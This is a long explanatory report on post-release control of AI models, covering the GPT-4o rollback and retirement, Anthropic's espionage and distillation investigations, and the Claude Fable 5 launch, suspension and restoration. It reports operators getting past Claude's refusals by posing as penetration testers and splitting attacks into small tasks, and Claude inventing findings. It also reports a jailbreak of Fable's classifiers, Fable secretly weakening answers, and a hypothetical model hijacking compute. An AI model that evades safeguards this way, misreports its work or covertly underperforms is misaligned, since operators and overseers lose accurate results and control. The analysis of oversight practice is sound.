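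O'Brien and colleagues also note that a company may have to withdraw earlier versions along with the current one if it is unclear whether reverting to them would solve the problem. OpenAI faced a mild form of this question with GG and decided that the gains in mathematics and coding were worth keeping.

The developer has to do most of the work before anything goes wrong, by deciding which dangers to watch for, what evidence should trigger which response, and who has the authority to act. The paper recommends a written plan and staff who have practised it. In another scenario, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests in the middle of the night to get more computing power. An automatic limit cuts off most users once more than 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the leader of the security team consults the plan and shuts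 the model down without their approval.

That trigger would not have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o, because users had rated its answers well. Developers need triggers that do not depend on customer satisfaction, such as repeated tests of the deployed model or searches of conversations for signs of distress. OpenAI has since added searches for signs of suicide and self-harm.

O'Brien and colleagues also want customers in safety-critical work to have a fallback ready, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They want contracts to allow for corrections and to make exceptions to any guarantee of continuous service, so that a developer is not under pressure to restore a dangerous model. They want the developer to test the repair extensively before restoring a model, ideally with outsiders involved.

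The authors call prevention "the best cure" and do not offer any of this as a substitute for testing before release. They worry that competition will tempt companies to play down risks before launch and count on fixing them later.

### When users don't want the model withdrawn

O'Brien and colleagues expected a model to become harder to withdraw as customers came to depend on it. Shutting it down can break the applications built on it, send customers to competitors and, in some industries, endanger lives. They observed that Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before much could depend on either. The April update to GPT-4o was a similar case. It had been live for a few days, its most vocal users hated it, and an older version was ready to replace it.

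On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o itself, rather than just an update to it, for most users. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, the protest was so strong that the company reversed its decision within 24 hours. It brought the model back for paying subscribers. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English-language posts from those days under the hashtag #keep4o. About 13% described depending on the model for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Posts that complained of losing a choice were more likely to talk about users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they are evidence of what the protesters cared about but not of how many users agreed with them.

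OpenAI then tried a correction without withdrawing the model. In September it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional subject, whichever model the user had picked. This is close to what the toolkit recommends, which is to restrict only the risky conversations. Users who wanted GPT-4o objected to this as well.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that it had built the warmth and creativity people missed into newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The figure was low partly because free users had not got the model back. Given the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported for 2025, it could still mean several hundred thousand people. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, although Wu,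 who collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, found that the protest peaked around the final retirement rather than the first removal.

O'Brien and colleagues correctly predicted that dependence would make withdrawal difficult, but they were thinking mainly of businesses whose software would stop working. The dependence on GPT-4o was somewhat different. Among the posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or an ongoing relationship with it, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent. It is hard to see how users could plan a fallback for a relationship, as customers can for a broken application.

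Such attachment can be part of the danger. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of psychological safety across GPT models, cites one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement may lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. On this view, the longer a developer leaves a sycophantic model in service, the more people will resist the correction. But the protesters' reasons varied, and many simply preferred GPT-4o's style or had fitted it into their work. OpenAI also had its own motives for listening to them. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

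GPT-4o's retirement is an imperfect test of an emergency withdrawal, since OpenAI presented it as a way to concentrate on newer models, not as a response to danger. Facing an imminent catastrophe, OpenAI might well ignore a protest like the one it gave in to in August 2025. The retirement does show how much easier it is to withdraw a model with time to prepare. OpenAI gave two weeks' notice and had already adjusted a replacement to address the complaints. It now offers large organisations that rely on an older model a limited period of continued access, described in *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

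Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, but on 17 February OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the version that had followed ChatGPT's updates. Wu found in August 2026 that the newest version still available dated from November 2024, so the GPT-4o that many of the protesters had known was no longer available to them anywhere.

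## Claude misuse investigations: acting on accounts after release

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by changing the model for everyone. When a problem comes from particular customers, a developer can act on their accounts instead. Anthropic did this in two investigations it disclosed in November 2025 and February 2026. One concerned spies who used its model Claude to break into computer networks, and the other concerned AI companies that copied Claude's abilities by sending it millions of requests.

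### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its tool for having Claude write and run software, to attack organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

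The operators chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small jobs for several copies of Claude, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, so the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms that were testing defences. The jobs looked legitimate individually, and the copies of Claude doing them lacked the wider context.

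Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, while the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have credentials that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

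Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. Its report does not give a start date for the campaign, so the time to detection is unknown, but it was long enough for several intrusions to succeed. The bans may not have ended those intrusions, because Anthropic found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams. Anthropic could stop the use of Claude in the operation, but it was up to the victims to remove the intruders.

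### What outside experts doubted

Many security specialists were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes him along with Daniel Card, who called the affair "a marketing stunt". It also quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get more out of AI models than everyone else does. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told US Senator Chris Murphy that people who wanted regulatory capture were manipulating him.

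Outsiders could check little of Anthropic's account, though that doesn't show that the campaign didn't happen. Anthropic held the logs, wrote the report and sells the product, and the 80 to 90% figure is the hardest part for outsiders to test. In *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, Toby Murray sensibly argued that defenders would be foolish to assume AI-enabled hacking will stay weak, whatever the details of this campaign.

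Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic's account, although it also comes from Anthropic. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that state services, criminal groups and lone hackers had all adopted similar methods, and that free software now reproduces much of the tooling. This time the company also published indicators of compromise.

### From one model to a whole operation

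Testers examining a single model before release can measure how well it breaks into a practice network or how often it refuses a harmful request, but they cannot know who will use it, with what tools, or how a customer will combine its answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as still immature, particularly because a frontier system's capabilities depend on its prompts, its tools and the software around it. In the espionage case, that software kept track of each attack and carried results between sessions, and the hacking tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones.

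A developer with logs can look at an account's behaviour over weeks. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that the most dangerous users differed from the rest in how they orchestrated the AI's work, and no longer in technical skill. An investigator can hardly judge that from one request, since a beginner and a spy may both ask how to scan a network.

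Sometimes investigators can't detect misuse by examining a single account. In April 2026 Anthropic found a Chinese app studio using Claude to run more than 4,700 fictional people on over 20 dating apps, which advertised their members as human. At least 25,000 people talked to these characters in two weeks. The instructions given to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing product, and nothing in any single conversation showed that the user was paying to talk to a fictional person. To detect the fraud, an investigator had to connect the conversations with the apps, the payments and the studio's other accounts.

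Accounts can also make several people look like one. One account in Anthropic's September report belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals spent about three weeks attacking new targets with an API key stolen in an earlier break-in. Suspending an account like that may be necessary, but it punishes the key's owner, who is also a victim. Anthropic therefore tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts and act against all of them together, and it can require users to prove their identity.

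The same reasoning applies to groups of AI agents. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes research from December 2025 on networks of specialised agents that could together do what no single agent could. The researchers recommended supplementing the safety work on each model with controls on the whole network, such as circuit breakers and oversight of collective behaviour. GTG-1002 ran a simple network of this kind, with people in charge. A developer's own agents may need similar oversight, as OpenAI's did in the Hugging Face breach.

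### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Cross-account monitoring matters most for distillation, because the individual requests are often harmless. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their models on Claude's answers. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that control large numbers of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

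Anthropic gives an example of a typical prompt that asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any business might send such a prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggested that somebody was collecting training data. Anthropic linked the accounts to particular companies by comparing network addresses, payment methods, timing and other data about the requests. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

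Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new version of Claude during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

Distillation campaigns against Claude continued after the disclosure. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic had attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese companies and raised its count of Alibaba's exchanges to 151 million.

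| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count given |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
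| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors.

The counts cover different periods, and part of the increase may come from better detection. The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much ability one model gained from another. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Anthropic competes with all these companies and cites the campaigns as a reason for the controls on chip exports to China that it has long supported.

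The US government has backed the main accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint warning from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, names every company in the table except Xiaomi, and adds StepFun. It describes campaigns against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies are hardly neutral in a contest with China, but their account draws on more than the campaigns against Claude.

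### What a ban leaves undone

The most obvious weakness of acting on accounts is that it can be too slow. One criminal in Anthropic's September report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another breach, bulk data theft followed first access within hours. A ten-day investigation can protect later victims, but not those whose data has already been stolen. As agents do more of the work, attackers do more harm per hour, so developers need automatic checks that act before a human investigator understands the case. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic said it was building prototypes of early detection systems for autonomous attacks.

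Banned customers also come back. When Anthropic closed a group of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. Bans still raise costs and interrupt use, but for a well-funded company they may be little more than a business expense.

Distillation is the harder problem because the customer keeps the answers. Most of them may be answers that Anthropic would give to anyone else, so a filter for dangerous content is unlikely to block them. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distilling a frontier model can help another model gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the collected exchanges contain little about those subjects. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the new model, and its developer may publish the weights. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes transcripts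 less useful for training but does not affect those that others already hold.

Some evidence favours building in protection before release. Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from Claude Fable 5, which launched with stronger safeguards in that area, and eventually gave up. Its staff switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, which they thought had weaker protection. The launch safeguards did more in this case than later bans had done in others, though partly by sending Zhipu to a competitor. They also covered only some of Fable's capabilities. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, Moonshot extracted significant amounts of Fable 5 data to train its Kimi K3 model.

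### Sharing information between companies

Each developer sees only its own traffic, and people who misuse AI can exploit this. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, a second company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. The makers of the picture model would have seen only portrait editing. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say that people who distill AI models spread their work over several providers so that none can detect the whole campaign.

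The natural response is for companies to share what they know, and the three agencies recommend matching activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access. Some sharing already happens. Anthropic passed its findings on the dating apps to the other AI companies involved, and told Apple and Google how the apps had evaded their store reviews. After its February investigation, it also shared technical indicators of distillation with other laboratories and cloud providers.

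Sharing is also delayed because one company must first recognise a problem and then decide that it can safely tell its competitors. *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) records a December 2025 congressional hearing at which Anthropic's Logan Graham was a witness. Representative Shri Thanedar pointed out that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share data on cyber threats, was due to expire the following month, and he asked for a ten-year extension. Even while in force, such a law may not cover dating scams or distillation campaigns, which are less obviously cyber threats. Sharing also cannot help much with open-weight models.

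### Private policing

A company that investigates its customers writes the rules, searches for violations, decides who is guilty, punishes them and chooses which cases to publish. When a government does all this, courts can usually review its actions.

The searches can be broad. Anthropic recently examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says AI providers are gaining insight into real-world threats that even governments lack, partly because researchers accidentally disclose secrets to Claude. The company thinks this insight could inform policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement, which a scientist who asked Claude for help with a progress report may not have expected.

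Some of the people whose data Anthropic saw had never chosen to use Claude. Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from its customers to Claude over ten days, and DeepSeek did something similar. Anthropic's investigators found surveillance footage of a targeted individual and working passwords for a Russian government database in the forwarded material. The Chinese companies were responsible for sending it, but the episode shows how much a provider can learn about people it has no agreement with.

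Anthropic's biology cases are its best defence. Two researchers used Claude for work on toxins that could lead to painkillers or weapons, and the company's biological classifier let most of it through by design. The classifier blocks information that would help novices make known weapons, but in advanced research it cannot reliably distinguish good purposes from bad ones using the text alone. Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from an unsupported region, not for the research. It concludes that developers need to know which institution a user belongs to and keep some data to identify misuse, an issue also raised by Claude Fable 5's data retention rule. A developer that knows nothing about its users would have to refuse such questions from everyone, including researchers trying to develop painkillers.

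That is a good argument for monitoring where the possible harm is severe, but a weaker one for letting the company be the only judge. AI Dungeon's automated system banned innocent players in 2021, and some of the newer measures would make mistakes harder to notice. The three US agencies advise developers to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A legitimate researcher under suspicion would get worse answers without knowing it, and so would not know to appeal. Information sharing makes mistakes more serious, because a mistaken ban at one company could lead others to ban the same customer. An appeals process and outside auditors with access to the logs would address much of this objection while allowing monitoring to continue. Auditors could also have settled some of the arguments about the espionage report.

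Anthropic has since extended its rules to conduct that may harm no one. On 8 October 2026, it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, effective 12 November, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models* (2026). The ban covers models that customers were already using. It applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research.

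Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, while Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. If Suleyman is right, the rule restricts what people may type to a machine in order to protect a victim that doesn't exist. A private company may set such terms for its own product, and this one is narrow enough that few users will notice it. But Anthropic settled a disputed moral question for all its customers, and it can enforce the rule only by examining their conversations with Claude.

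## Claude Fable 5: released, suspended and restored

Anthropic itself decided which customers to cut off in its misuse investigations, but in June 2026 the US government imposed a much larger restriction. Three days after Anthropic released its most capable model to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to stop foreigners from using it, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone. Access returned on 1 July with a stricter classifier.

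### Why Anthropic thought it could release the model

In April 2026 Anthropic would not offer its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, a skill that attackers could also use. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Willison's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic wanted software makers to have a head start, so it gave Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and other organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing to search their own products for flaws, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported. Amazon's cloud service also offered the model, but only to organisations on an approved list, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research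 Preview)* (2026).

The programme began with about 50 partners, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026), and Anthropic later added about 150 more. The programme was already a release of access, though a very narrow one.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) puts the model's underlying cyber skills modestly above those of the earlier Mythos Preview, but its safeguards were different. Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to offer such capabilities to all its users once it could reliably prevent misuse. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of staff working on the problem by moving people from other teams.

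Anthropic then had people attack the safeguards. An external bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. One outside tester found that Fable complied with none of its harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the tester used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

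Anthropic judged the model safe enough to serve on the assumption that the company would keep watching for attacks and updating its defences after release. It could not have made the same case for publishing the weights.

The judgement was closer in biology. In one exercise, teams of one biologist and one expert in using language models had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Two of the three teams with generalist biologists outperformed all three teams with specialists. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It rated the remaining risk of catastrophe as low, though higher than for any previous model.

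Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. It had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week earlier, and Forrester, a market research firm, thought the company would never hold back its best model indefinitely. Anthropic openly preferred launching quickly with overly broad safeguards to launching later with precise ones, and it planned to narrow the safeguards over time. Narrowing them could change the risk considerably, but a rule that applied only on launch day would not cover those changes.

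### One set of weights, several products

Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, with the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Glasswing partners could use it without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic also planned a programme to give vetted biologists the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards, but with its cyber safeguards still in place.

Fable's main safeguards are classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation attempts. When a classifier triggers in one of Anthropic's apps, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus lacks the reasoning ability to complete the riskiest requests. API customers get a refusal with a reason by default, but can choose to have a weaker model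 answer. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy had listed handing a subject to a weaker model as an emergency measure, but Fable included it from launch.

Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, which it calls a safety margin. If a classifier blocked only clearly dangerous requests, anyone who got slightly past it would reach something dangerous. With the margin, they would reach only material that is probably harmless.

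The company said the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate varied widely between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus, so a chemist might hardly have been able to use Fable for work, while a novelist might never have noticed the classifiers. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

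This arrangement makes it hard to apply a single release decision to a model. Anthropic had decided that the same weights were safe for the public with one set of classifiers, safe for a few hundred organisations with fewer classifiers, and unsafe for the public with none. An official assessing whether the model was safe to release would have had to specify the users and the safeguards. Forrester raised a related concern on behalf of business customers, who depend on the classifiers but cannot adjust them. Anthropic alone decides how much to block, without any real public governance.

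### Thirty days of records

Some businesses buy AI services on zero-retention terms, under which the provider does not store their prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic ended this option for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability. It required all traffic to be stored for at least 30 days, with no opt-out, and this requirement overrode existing agreements. Eligible customers could keep zero retention on Anthropic's older models.

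Anthropic wanted the records so that investigators could connect the separate requests of an operation like the 2025 espionage campaign. It promised not to train new models on the data, to log each time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days except in a few cases such as safety investigations.

Customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud also had to turn on data retention before they could use the models, although Anthropic said the stored data would stay in those companies' clouds. InfoQ (2026) warned that security tools already monitoring Bedrock would miss the change unless customers configured them to look for it. Amazon recommended using Fable in separate projects and keeping live business systems on zero-retention terms.

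Many regulated businesses, including banks, healthcare providers and law firms, could not accept the data retention requirement because their privacy obligations ruled it out, and Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the models, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic dropped the requirement less than three months after launch.

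A bank is unlikely to be an attacker itself, but criminals with a stolen API key could hide behind a trustworthy customer whose records aren't stored. Anthropic had also cited the 30-day records in its defence of Fable 5, so it needed a somewhat different safety argument for later versions served without them. Customers can negotiate to reduce a developer's continuing control after release, much as they can resist the withdrawal of a model they like.

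### Limits that users could not see

Fable launched with another restriction, which Anthropic described in its 319-page system card. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the systems used to train them, Fable would give a deliberately weaker answer without saying so. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, by Goldman (2026), reports that the company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

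The original system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, listed several ways Anthropic could weaken the answer. The company could alter the user's prompt before the model received it. It could also use steering vectors, numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training to change how the model handled these requests.

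Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already forbade using Claude to develop competing models, and it argued that a technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms. Critics said the company was protecting its lead. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that safety was an excuse for monopoly.

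Anthropic apologised and ended the secrecy within about two days, but kept the restriction. It would now visibly redirect flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who writes Interconnects, had asked on launch day why Anthropic did not simply do this. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting such work altogether.

Anthropic said the secrecy let it launch sooner. People can probe a visible safeguard until they find a way around it, so making one robust takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Other developers will be tempted to do the same, especially now that US agencies recommend similar secrecy against suspected distillers.

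The protest started because Anthropic had disclosed the policy. A customer who received a weakened answer would have struggled to tell it from an ordinary mistake. Someone with a downloaded model can at least rerun the same weights and compare the results, but a user of a served model cannot tell what the provider has changed between the prompt and the reply. Outside testing before release might not help either, since a tester who asked about poetry or tax law would get the full model. Users need the developer to disclose such limits, and outsiders need a way to check that the disclosure is complete.

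### The order of 12 June

The argument over hidden limits had barely ended when the government stepped in.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 23 June | A customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
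| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Public access to Fable 5 returns |

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

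Within hours of the order, Anthropic disabled both models for all users and asked Amazon to do the same on its cloud. The order did not require cutting off Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. The company's other models, including Opus 4.8, remained available.

A developer can restrict users only by characteristics it has recorded. Anthropic could tell a Glasswing partner from a member of the public, but not a Canadian from an American who shared an office and a company account. Collecting proof of citizenship from everyone would have let it follow the order more precisely, but would have considerably reduced its users' privacy. The complete shutdown also gave American customers a reason to care about an order aimed at foreigners, and *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*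 (Reddie, 2026) notes that the shutdown may have served a political purpose.

Anthropic said it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. Businesses had to find every tool that used it, including software set to adopt the newest Claude model automatically. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), client guidance from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommended checking whether foreign staff or contractors could still reach the models indirectly. It also warned that switching to another model might require a new review of data handling and customer commitments.

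The disruption could have been much worse. Fable had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it, and those that had could fall back on Opus 4.8.

### Was access an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new rule. The government had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

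Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Commerce gave. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is an export regulation that requires licences where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thought that Fable's reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis, but knew of no precedent for applying that ground to every foreigner in the world.

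A more basic difficulty was that export law controls the transfer of technology, and a person who sends Fable a question receives an answer but none of the technology behind it. Commerce's export bureau had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

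Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's possible reply that access amounts to a transfer because it makes distillation possible. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it with considerable work. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make that an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to Fable one.

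Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more willing to accept the government's authority and called its legal framework plausible on its face. He suggested that some individual answers, such as those that enable a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology. But Commerce had banned foreigners from receiving harmless answers too, so even on that theory it would have needed to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous ones. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

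### What the bypass had opened

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They had used it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Amazon was in an unusual position to report this because it was a major investor in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power, sold its models and was a Glasswing partner. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the concern to the White House.

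David Sacks, the former White House official for AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could enable the working use of a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the company had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety" and that this left export controls as a last resort.

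Anthropic said the problem was much smaller. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the report it believed was behind the order showed a narrow bypass that exposed minor flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. On this evidence, the bypass got users past Fable's safety margin but did not give them access to the capabilities that made Mythos dangerous.

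The comparison is the best public evidence on the dispute, although Anthropic carried it out and had reason to want that result. The government published nothing comparable. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was responsible for such assessments (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes the emergency order harder to explain, though strong safeguards can still have one serious flaw.

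Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. The company had called the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so they found it unsurprising that the government acted after hearing the safeguards had failed. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes this point on the condition that the safeguards really are easy to bypass. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, said more bluntly that Anthropic had written the legal case for the order and called it branding.

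Anthropic replied that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no developer could launch a frontier model, because nobody knows how to make one completely resistant to jailbreaks. This is a good argument against treating every bypass as an emergency, but it doesn't rule out a stricter standard for the model with the strongest hacking skills. Applying such a standard would require an agreed measure of how serious a bypass is, and in June the two sides had none. Public accounts also differ on whether Anthropic had a fair chance to fix the flaw while the model was running, which is the most important question in judging whether the shutdown was necessary.

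### How access returned

Mythos 5 was restored first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations, which Anthropic said operated and defended critical infrastructure, from the licence requirement. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable, which refused far more requests, stayed suspended for another five days. The government knew who would use Mythos but knew nothing about most of Fable's users. Anthropic had relied on classifiers to make general access safe, but Commerce was at first willing to allow access only for named organisations.

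During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers were not detailed enough to help an attacker. On 30 June Lutnick wrote that the models no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). He also posted on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). Users of Anthropic's own services regained access to Fable the next day, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft still had to restore it on their clouds.

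Users got a more restrictive version. They had complained about over-blocking since launch, and Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This mostly affected programmers who had nothing to do with the bypass.

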